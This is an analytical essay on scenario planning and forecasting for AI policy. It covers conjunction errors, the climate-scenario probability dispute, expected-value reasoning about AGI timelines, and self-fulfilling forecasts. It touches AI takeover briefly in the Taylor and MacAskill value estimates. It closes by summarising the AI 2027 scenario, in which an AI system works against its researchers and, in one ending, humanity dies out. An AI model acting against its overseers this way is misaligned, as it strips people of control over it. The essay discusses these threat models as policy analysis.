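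The method suits grand plans better than modest ones. The AI Futures Project's example is legal liability for AI companies. If a company is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and isn't sure it can control its newest model, the threat of a lawsuit next year will hardly affect what it does next week. But liability might prevent many smaller harms in futures where courts have time to act. For such policies, the group suggests writing a story in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach it. Answering that requires a judgment about probability, which the story doesn't provide.

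### Do scenarios improve judgement?

A detailed story can seem likelier than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance of an event in the following year. One group judged a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other judged a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second can't be likelier than the first, because every future that contains both events contains the suspension:

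P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Yet *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reported an average estimate of 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. No analyst saw both questions, so none openly contradicted themselves, and none had a chance to notice the problem. People who read a single scenario don't have that chance either.

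Even a long scenario that follows its writers' best guess at every step will probably not happen, because it combines many events. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. The AI Futures Project warns of this effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland note in *AI 2027* that their scenario shows roughly the course they consider most likely, though their median dates for AGI were somewhat later.

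Paul Schoemaker thought planners could put this weakness to use. People tend to be too sure of their forecasts, so several vivid stories with different outcomes might make them less confident in any one. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he reported experiments in which management students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios. The ranges tended to widen, which is probably an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But wider ranges aren't necessarily more accurate, and to know whether the students' ranges had become about wide enough, someone would have to compare many of them with what happened.

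Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, studied a different bias. People often choose differently when someone describes the same option by its chance of success instead of its chance of failure. In their experiment, participants who used scenario planning showed less of this bias and scored higher on a measure of decision quality. No company carried out these decisions, so the measure can't reflect how they would have turned out.

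The experiment closest to real planning gave less encouraging results for Schoemaker's idea. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, asked practitioners to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. Using several scenarios produced no general change in their confidence. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell with how well it did in the scenario they had just used. They also came to prefer more flexible investments, as advocates of adaptive plans would hope. But if judgements depend on the scenario used, whoever chooses the scenarios has a good deal of influence over the result.

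All these experiments were short, and the participants didn't have to live with their choices. A minister works on a policy for years, under pressure from colleagues, lobbyists and voters, and may commission scenarios to support a decision she has already made. Nobody has assigned governments at random to use scenarios and then compared their policies. So the experiments give some evidence that scenarios change what people notice and prefer, but very little about whether governments that use them do better.

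### The climate dispute over probabilities

Climate researchers have long argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to call any of them more likely than another. In 2001 the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by the end of the century.

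The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) that nobody could plan with such a range unless they knew how likely its different parts were. He argued that if experts didn't estimate those likelihoods, people who knew less would guess them. Even if every scenario is equally likely, it doesn't follow that every temperature in the range is, though that is the most natural guess. Warming depends both on emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them, and extreme warming requires both to be high. Similarly, when you roll two dice, every face is equally likely, but a total of seven is six times as likely as a total of 12.

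Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, refused to assign them probabilities in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). Scientists can estimate how the climate responds by measuring it repeatedly, but emissions in 2100 depend on births, inventions and political choices that nobody can sample. Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities for emissions would be expert opinion presented as measurement, and that people would then stop taking the uncertainty seriously.

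Later events support Schneider on one point. A subsequent set of four pathways included RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that greenhouse gases would be trapping in 2100. It combined rapid population growth, slow technical progress and heavy coal use, and was near the top of the range for a world without climate policy. The pathways came without likelihoods, but many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual" and presented its effects as what would happen if governments did nothing more. In *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 generally required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100. They thought policies already in place would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with the nearly 5°C usual for RCP8.5.

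Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO₂ Emissions* (2020) that the pathway's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of actual emissions, and that it was still useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. Both sides can be right, since a pathway can match emissions for 15 years and still become very unlikely by year 90. An engineer designing a sea wall may also want to test it against RCP8.5 because the pathway is extreme. The mistake was to use a stress test as a forecast, and leaving out probabilities did not prevent it.

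Probabilities published in 2000 may not have been accurate. Experts were slow to foresee how cheap solar power would become, so they might well have overestimated the probability of coal-heavy futures. But they could have corrected a published figure as solar prices fell. In its 2021 report, the IPCC did describe the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but by then the label "business as usual" had long been established.

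### What kind of probability could an AI scenario carry?

The AI scenario sets follow Grübler and Nakicenovic in not assigning likelihoods. The Centre for Future Generations decided against them so that readers would take each possibility seriously, and the Government Office for Science ruled them out of scope. But the Government Office for Science's key findings include the expectation that a few companies will keep dominating the most advanced AI, which seems to make some of its scenarios more likely than others. Readers will notice hints like this and have to guess how strong they are.

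Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to update as new evidence arrives. In Plateau, written by July 2025, progress has levelled off by late 2026 and general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that by February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with about 50% success. Specialised coding agents do well in Plateau too, so the estimate doesn't refute the scenario, but it gives a reader in autumn 2026 good reason to find it less likely than before. Because the Centre never gave Plateau a likelihood that could be lowered, it still has the same standing as the other four scenarios.

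Giving each story a probability wouldn't work either. Any story detailed enough to be useful will almost certainly not happen exactly as written. The British scenarios also overlap, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 1. A probability makes more sense for a broad, clearly defined group of futures. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and treat Take-Off as one illustration of how that might happen.

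For some decisions the official needs very little of this. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan. Defence planners argue about the probability of that war, but they don't wait to agree before planning for it, because it is plausible, its consequences would be enormous, and nobody could improvise a response. They recommend treating AGI forecasts in the same way, as a means of choosing which scenarios to prepare for. This works when preparing is cheap compared with the loss it would prevent:

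prepare if p > cost of preparing / loss prevented

If an emergency team costs £20 million a year and would save £4 billion in a crisis, it is worth having as long as the chance of that crisis is above 0.5% a year. Planners can therefore agree to fund the team even if some put the chance at 2% and others at 20%. No government can afford a team for every imaginable crisis, so planners who prepare only for "plausible" ones are already making a rough judgment of probability.

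Rough agreement of this kind isn't enough when the responses exclude one another, as most of the players' preferred responses did in Robot Insurgency. Whether to mobilise against China or ask it for help, for example, depends on how likely it is that China is responsible. The official's choice between licensing and leaving companies alone may also depend on probabilities. For such choices, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the date of AGI would change under a particular law. The official would then have two rough probabilities for each group of futures, one with her law and one without it. Forecasters could revise these much faster than anyone can rewrite the scenarios. The British government's first set of AI scenarios, written in 2023, wasn't published until April 2025.

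## Should one prepare for the likeliest future or the one where action matters most?

Suppose forecasters tell the official that one group of futures has a 70% chance and another has a 10% chance. It seems natural to prepare for the likelier one, but a forecast gives her only half of what she needs. To find out what an action is worth, she has to multiply the probability of each future by the difference the action would make there, and add up the results:

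gain(a) = p(s₁) × d(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × d(a, s₂) + … + p(sₙ) × d(a, sₙ)

Here *d(a, s)* is how much better future *s* goes if she takes action *a* than if she doesn't. This is the expected utility formula with the value of doing nothing subtracted from each term. The probabilities are for things she can't affect, such as how hard it is to automate AI research.

Suppose she can pay for only one of two projects. The first would gain 1 in the 70% future and nothing in the others, so its expected gain is 0.7. The second would gain 15 in the 10% future and nothing in the others, so its expected gain is 1.5. She should choose the second, even though it is aimed at an unlikely future. Likelihood still matters, because if that future had only a 4% chance, the second project's expected gain would be 0.6 and she should choose the first.

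In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of how the most likely date can mislead. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI would first match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% in later terms. Someone who accepted this forecast and planned only for the next term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

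### The costs of preparing too little and too much

Many people argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may write confused rules in a hurry. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has only trained experts and built testing centres early, and these are useful anyway.

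But money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. The cost of complying with rules favours large companies over small ones, and restrictions on open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Nobody can count the research that scientists never began because of a bad rule. These harms are spread thinly and arrive late, so planners tend to give them too little weight. The argument for preparing for speculative dangers also has no obvious stopping point, since someone can defend any further spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

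A precaution that costs £100 million to run and would prevent a loss of £10 billion is worth having if the chance of that loss is above 1%. If it also delays useful products at a cost of £900 million, the chance has to be above 10%. An official who leaves out the delay because nobody has measured it will adopt the precaution once the chance passes 1%, a tenth of the probability needed to justify it.

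Sarma and colleagues recommend that, for security, governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing centre too early would do much less harm than having a dangerous model that nobody is able to test. This argument is convincing for testing centres, but a law that restricts companies could do great harm if it is either too strict or too weak, so the same reasoning doesn't settle whether to pass one.

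### When is work on a risk worth most?

Ord had considered the timing of such work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*. One reason to work later is that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

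Other considerations favour starting early:

- A movement that is heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course the sooner it does so.
- People who learn a skill early have longer to use it.
- Money can grow through investment, and recruits can find further recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some research has to happen in stages, and extra staff can't do the last stage before the first.

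Ord therefore recommended building up people, money and understanding first, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. His order-of-magnitude guesses were that specific research done immediately was plausibly worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was plausibly worth ten times as much. A commenter replied that a movement needs interesting research to gather around, and that people learn things by trying that they can't learn by planning. Ord had allowed for some early research for similar reasons.

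His advice depended on having decades. In the survey he cited, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If there are ten years left instead of 25, recruits have less time to find more recruits, and researchers can see more clearly what the dangerous systems will be like. The same reasoning then supports more direct work.

### Short timelines or long ones?

The writer tlevin, on the blog Multiplier (2026), argues for concentrating on short timelines, in which advanced AI arrives soon. The argument depends on when people will make the most important decisions about AI and how much one more person could affect them. In a short timeline, few people will have worked on AI's dangers, and those who do can focus on companies, techniques and politicians they already know. Governments and many others will have joined the work if advanced AI arrives later.

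The post starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the important decisions will be made. It multiplies the share for each period by a guess about leverage, meaning how much difference a person's work makes in that period.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
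| Share after weighting by leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Suppose a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 would make someone 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036. On the unweighted shares, she gives up 15 points and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18, so she should take the degree. On the weighted shares, she gives up 44 and gains only about 17, so she should not.

The answer changes once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times its level in the following eight years. The figure of 3 comes from an internal 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says it could be totally wrong. But someone who thinks early work has much more leverage doesn't need an exact number to decide against the degree.

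Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, adds a factor that this calculation leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second factor for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change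 the order.) The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a sudden advance makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to have greater influence by then.

A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced people who can start work at once may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large sums, so funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. The value of work that improves the future in other ways depends on the chance that no takeover spoils the result. Taylor and MacAskill expect that chance to rise with time, so they tentatively recommend planning for 2045 in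 such work.

They call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that estimates made on another day could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. The estimates also leave out how likely each date is, so anyone using them has to multiply by that probability. Despite these doubts, it still holds that solving one problem is worth less if another is likely to ruin the result.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds something similar for existential risk in general: a high estimate of overall risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. A simple model shows how this can happen. If every century carries the same chance *r* of catastrophe, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, then getting through this century is worth

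v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r

That is 5*v* if the risk is 20% a century and 50*v* if it is 2%. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is therefore worth ten times as much if the risk in later centuries is 2% rather than 20%. A pessimist can avoid this result by arguing that the risk is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he puts 80% of the probability between three and a hundred years away. He thinks that governments should hedge more against early AI and that specialists may have neglected projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

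That 80% has to be weighed against the good he could do by spending the time on shorter projects. If those did equal good whenever AI arrived, the book would need to do 1.25 times as much good as they would in the futures where it came out in time. If the shorter projects did three times as much good in the futures where AI arrived early, the book would need to do (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) / 0.8 = 1.75 times as much good as they would in the later ones. Ord also mentions the extra value of early work, and thinks long projects are often still the better choice, since a person's best option may be several times better than the next.

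He would regret his plan in the one future in five where AI came first. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact as a mistake.

### Can a government avoid the bet?

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States that doesn't depend on winning a race to AGI or on slowing it. They think the race is itself a danger, because it comes from the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable, for instance because missiles that could survive a surprise attack left each side with less reason to strike first. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would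 make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

This avoids a bet on the date of AGI, but it is harder to avoid one on how much the first country gains. Suppose that racing scores 50 points higher than riding it out if the first country's advantage is overwhelming, and 10 points lower if it isn't, because the race makes war more likely. With these invented numbers, a government should race if it thinks the probability of an overwhelming advantage is above one sixth. Frelinger and Mueller could answer that racing might also cause a catastrophe even if the advantage is overwhelming, which would raise the threshold, or that resilience would make such an advantage less likely. The government would then have to estimate those effects.

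Resilience may also reduce competitiveness less than it seems to. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that even a small advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive lead.

Others look for steps worth taking on almost any view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports strong agreement on such "no-regrets" actions at a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry figures in September 2025. Its options include independent testing of AI systems, crisis exercises, and an office to coordinate the government's work on AI risk. The label is slightly too generous, since even a useful office takes money and staff from something else, but the resources needed are small compared with the harm these steps might prevent.

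### Planning only for futures that can still go well

Some people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely plan only for the futures in which they could still prevent it. The formula partly supports this. A future contributes zero if nothing anyone does can save it or if it will go well anyway, because an action makes no difference there. A planner can therefore compare two plans by looking only at the futures where they matter.

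Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned against a habit that grows out of this reasoning in *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* (2022). People who assume one convenient fact tend to go on and assume others, until they are planning for a world very unlike the real one. A campaigner might assume that progress will be slow, that the leading companies will cooperate, that governments will act in time, and that present safety methods will keep working. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

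0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

The four assumptions may not be independent. Slow progress, for example, would give governments more time to act, so the chance that all four hold could be higher than 6.25%. But the campaigner still has to estimate that chance and multiply the plan's gain by it. At 6.25%, a plan that gains 100 if all four hold has an expected gain of 6.25. A less ambitious plan that gains 20 and needs only one of the assumptions, which has a 50% chance of holding, has an expected gain of 10.

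Treating the other futures as lost is also dangerous, because the plan can do harm in them. Suppose the plan is to share safety research that could also make AI systems more capable. If the companies don't cooperate, sharing it might speed up a race and make things worse. If the plan loses 8 whenever any of the assumptions fails, its expected gain is 0.0625 × 100 − 0.9375 × 8 = −1.25, so the campaigner would do better to do nothing. A planner may leave a future out of the sum only if the plan makes no difference there, not merely because the campaign will probably lose there anyway.

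### When waiting is better

So far the choice has been between acting and not acting, but sometimes one can wait and find out more. Take a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can't recall afterwards. It thinks there is a 70% chance that publication is safe and would gain 10, and a 30% chance that it is dangerous and would lose 20. Waiting a year would reduce the gain to 8 but show whether publication is safe.

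| Choice | Safe (70%) | Dangerous (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, so a company that compared only those two options would publish, even though waiting is much better than either. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of a natural area as their example. Taking an irreversible step means losing the chance to use what one learns later, and that loss should count against taking it.

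The advantage of waiting disappears if the company learns nothing during the year. Publishing at the end of it would then have an expected gain of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4, so the company would not publish and would end up with zero. If the company has only a chance *q* of learning the answer during the year, waiting is worth 5.6*q*, which is better than publishing now when *q* is above about 18%.

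Delay can also be irreversible. Suppose a government needs two years to train inspectors, at a cost of 2, and there is a 30% chance that a danger will arrive in two years, when the inspectors would prevent losses of 20. Starting now has an expected gain of 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4. If the government waits a year for better evidence, it may be too late to train anyone by the time it learns that the danger is real. Ord thinks much of the uncertainty about AI timelines is like this, because it probably won't go away until the events have begun, and by then only crude responses will be left. He compares a minister who carries on as usual to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes that it won't.

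### Dividing effort across a field

One person usually can't prepare for many futures. Half a doctorate is of little use, and a researcher who changes topics every year never becomes an expert in any of them. But a field with hundreds of people can work on several futures at once, and it should if the first people to work on a problem achieve more than those who join later.

Suppose early AI has a 20% chance and late AI 80%, work on early AI matters three times as much if early AI comes, and what *n* people achieve grows with the square root of *n*. If a field of 100 people puts *n* of them on early AI, its expected achievement is

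0.2 × 3 × √n + 0.8 × √(100 − n)

If everyone works on early AI, the total is 6, and if everyone works on late AI, it is 8. The best division is 36 people on early AI and 64 on late AI, which gives 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. The field divides its effort because returns diminish, not because of risk aversion.

A newcomer should then consider what others are already working on. If 70 people work on early AI and 30 on late AI, one more person adds about twice as much by working on late AI, even if she agrees with everyone else about the probabilities. Two people with the same beliefs may reasonably prepare for different futures, especially if they have different skills.

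Ord and tlevin disagree less than they seem to, because neither is sure how specialists currently divide their work. Ord suspects that specialists may have moved from hedging to betting on early AI, but says it is hard to know what everyone is working on. In Multiplier, tlevin isn't sure that the AI safety field is far from the division the weighted figures imply. A count of how many people work on each kind of future would help a newcomer more than a slightly better forecast.

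### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The formula leads to strange choices when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Suppose a donor can fund a charity that is certain to save 1,000 lives, or give the same money to a stranger who says it has a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving a million billion future lives. The stranger's offer is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, so under the formula the donor should accept it. If the donor objects that the chance is a thousand times smaller, the stranger can claim the number of lives is a thousand times larger.

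The donor might ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. But a factory following the same rule could divide a serious danger into many risks that each fall below the cut-off, and ignore them all. She might instead put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, but then she will hardly care whether she saves a billion lives or a trillion.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous gains. Someone with a certain gain is repeatedly offered a prize ten times as large in exchange for a 1% cut in the chance of winning it, so the chance falls from 100% to 99%, then to about 98%. Each exchange seems worthwhile, but after about 2,300 of them the chance is one in ten billion. Anyone who thinks this final gamble is worse than the certain gain must either turn down one of the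 exchanges or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

Most estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are much too high for this problem to arise. A 10% risk isn't tiny, and a government that could reduce it by one percentage point has ordinary reasons to do so. The problem can arise for an individual whose own chance of changing the outcome is minute. A voter may still reasonably go to the polls for a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election that affects 60 million people, and she can check that figure roughly against past results. A campaigner who claims a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the long-run future has no similar record to check, and so has little basis for choosing that figure over one in a trillion.

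## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, which the official has so far not taken into account. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton tells the story of a sound bank in 1932. Like any bank, it has lent out much of its depositors' money, so it can't repay all of them on the same day. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail. Depositors who believe it hurry to withdraw their savings, and the queues persuade others to join them, until the bank does fail.

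Merton pointed out that astronomers' predictions don't affect the orbit of Halley's comet, but depositors can hear a prediction and act on it. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of what it forecasts. It is self-fulfilling if it raises that chance, as the rumour did, and self-defeating if it lowers it, as when a radio station warns of a traffic jam and enough drivers take another road.

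Merton didn't think such runs were inevitable. Once the American government insured deposits, a rumour gave people much less reason to withdraw their money, and bank failures became rare. A forecast's effect depends on the situation of the people who hear it, and a government may find it easier to change that situation than to change what people predict.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

If people react to forecasts, it might seem that nobody could reliably forecast their behaviour in public. Two papers from 1954 showed otherwise: Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and *The Predictability of Social Events* by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose she publishes a probability *p*, and the true probability after publication is *f(p)*. Her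 forecast is correct if

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call a value that satisfies this equation a fixed point. A private forecast doesn't have to satisfy the equation, because people can't react to a forecast they haven't seen.

One example is a published forecast of the chance that two countries will race each other to AGI. These invented figures show two ways their governments might respond to it.

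| Published chance of a race | True chance if alarm makes governments hurry | True chance if alarm makes governments negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If alarm makes governments hurry, 0.2 and 0.8 are both correct forecasts, because whichever one the governments believe will turn out to be right. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either one. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for both 0.2 and 0.8.

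Rewarding accuracy can favour the worse future, because nearly certain events are easy to predict. Suppose the two correct forecasts of the race were 0.4 and 0.95. Their expected scores would be 0.24 and 0.0475, where lower is better, so a forecaster paid according to her score should publish 0.95, which would make the race nearly certain.

A forecaster who would rather avoid a race can publish a 20% chance of one without saying anything false, as long as the governments believe her. She could also report that the chance is 20% if the governments expect little danger of a race and 80% if they expect a lot. That is more informative than either number alone, though each government would still have to guess what the other will expect.

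Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more alarms governments into negotiating, which lowers the chance of the event to 0.2, while a lower forecast leads to complacency, which raises the chance to 0.8. No forecast can then be correct. The forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by publishing exactly 0.5, although she knows that the true chance will then be 0.2.

The sudden jump at 0.5 causes the trouble. If the true chance instead fell smoothly as the published one rose, with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. At least one correct forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning its graph has no breaks. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so the graph starts on or above the line where the true chance equals the published one, and ends on or below it. An unbroken curve must meet that line somewhere, but a curve with a jump can skip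 over it. Simon assumed there were no such jumps, as did Grunberg and Modigliani.

That is a fair assumption for a large crowd, since people react at different levels of alarm. It seems less reasonable when one president makes the decision. But a forecaster who doesn't know how much alarm would move the president has to average over the possibilities, and that average may be smooth even though the president's decision changes abruptly.

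A correct forecast may still be very hard to find. Suppose the true chance falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 as the published chance rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The correct forecast is again 0.5, but publishing 0.51 would make the true chance 0.44. To do better, the forecaster would have to know very precisely how governments react to forecasts of AGI, and nobody knows much about that.

### Models that change their own data

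A bank that predicts which borrowers will default can learn about people's reactions by trial and error. It charges more to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments make some of them default, so its predictions affect the data from which it builds its next model. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, is a general theory of such cases. If *θ* stands for a model's settings and *D(θ)* for the data that result from using the model, there are two things a bank might want:

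stable: no other model would predict the data in D(θ) better than θ does

optimal: no other model θ′ would predict the data in D(θ′) better than θ predicts the data in D(θ)

A bank with a stable model has no reason to change it after looking at the latest defaults. An optimal model has the lowest error once the bank allows for how each model would change the data. In the race with correct forecasts of 0.4 and 0.95, both forecasts are stable, but only 0.95 is optimal. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to whether the borrowers, or the countries, are better off.

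Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Suppose the bank predicts a single default rate for everyone, and the actual rate is 5% plus half the predicted rate. If it starts by predicting 5%, it sees 7.5%. If it then predicts 7.5%, it sees 8.75%, and after more rounds the prediction settles at 10%. If the actual rate were 5% plus 1.2 times the prediction, the bank would see 11%, then 18.2%, then 26.8%, and would never settle at a workable rate. In general, retraining converges if

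ε < γ / β

Here *ε* is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss is the measure of error the bank tries to minimise. *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model's settings change, and *β* limits how fast the loss's slope can change. With squared error, as in the bank's case, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the response has to be less than one for one.

The theorem explains why some forecasters can correct for their own influence. A lender sees thousands of loans a year and can retrain its model every month. A forecaster of AGI can revise her forecast every quarter, but she can't easily separate the effects of her last forecast from those of ordinary news, and she has only one arrival of AGI to learn from.

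### Chips and elections

Moore's Law is a well-known forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the observation became the baseline for the American semiconductor industry's technology roadmaps, which companies, investors and governments used to plan research together. Moore said that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it doesn't keep to the trend.

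A shared date would help because a chip factory needs new machines, materials and design software at the same time, from different suppliers. A supplier that is two years early or two years late has no customers. This explains how the forecast could have mattered, but neither it nor Moore's opinion shows that it did, because nobody can compare the industry with a similar one that had no Moore's Law. The progress also had to be physically possible. Aircraft makers couldn't have doubled the speed of airliners every two years by agreeing on a roadmap, and chip progress slowed in the 2010s although the companies still wanted it to continue.

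Elections give better evidence because researchers can decide at random who sees a forecast. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed 4,151 American adults projections for a hypothetical Senate race. Participants saw the leading candidate's expected vote share, the probability of winning, or both. A 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the probability were more certain that the leader would win, and some mistook it for the vote share.

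In a second experiment, more than a thousand people played an election game for money. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their side won and lost $2 if it lost. They voted less often when the published probability of winning was far from 50%, but changes in the expected vote share had no clear effect.

So a prediction's effect can depend on how the forecaster expresses it. The experiments don't show that forecasts have ever changed the winner of an election. To do that, forecasts would have to keep more people at home on one side than on the other. Westwood and colleagues thought this might have happened in 2016, when confident forecasts of a Clinton victory were most prominent in outlets with liberal audiences, but they couldn't test it. A game played for a few dollars also lacks most of the reasons people vote, such as duty, habit and anger.

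Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Shared dates might also help safety researchers and regulators plan together, as the roadmaps helped chipmakers. But forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, so they may share the same errors and reinforce them. These effects all seem plausible, but Sarma and colleagues don't estimate how large any of them are. Their only detailed example is Moore's Law, a forecast that almost everyone wanted to come true.

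### The dispute over *AI 2027*

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which predicts an outcome its authors don't want. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027. OpenBrain has a system that can do the work of its best programmers by March, one that is better than any human at AI research by autumn, and superintelligence by December. Researchers find signs that the system is working against them, and a committee of ten company and government figures has to decide whether to stop using it. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using the system, and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending the committee stops using it, and people keep control and go on to settle the solar system.

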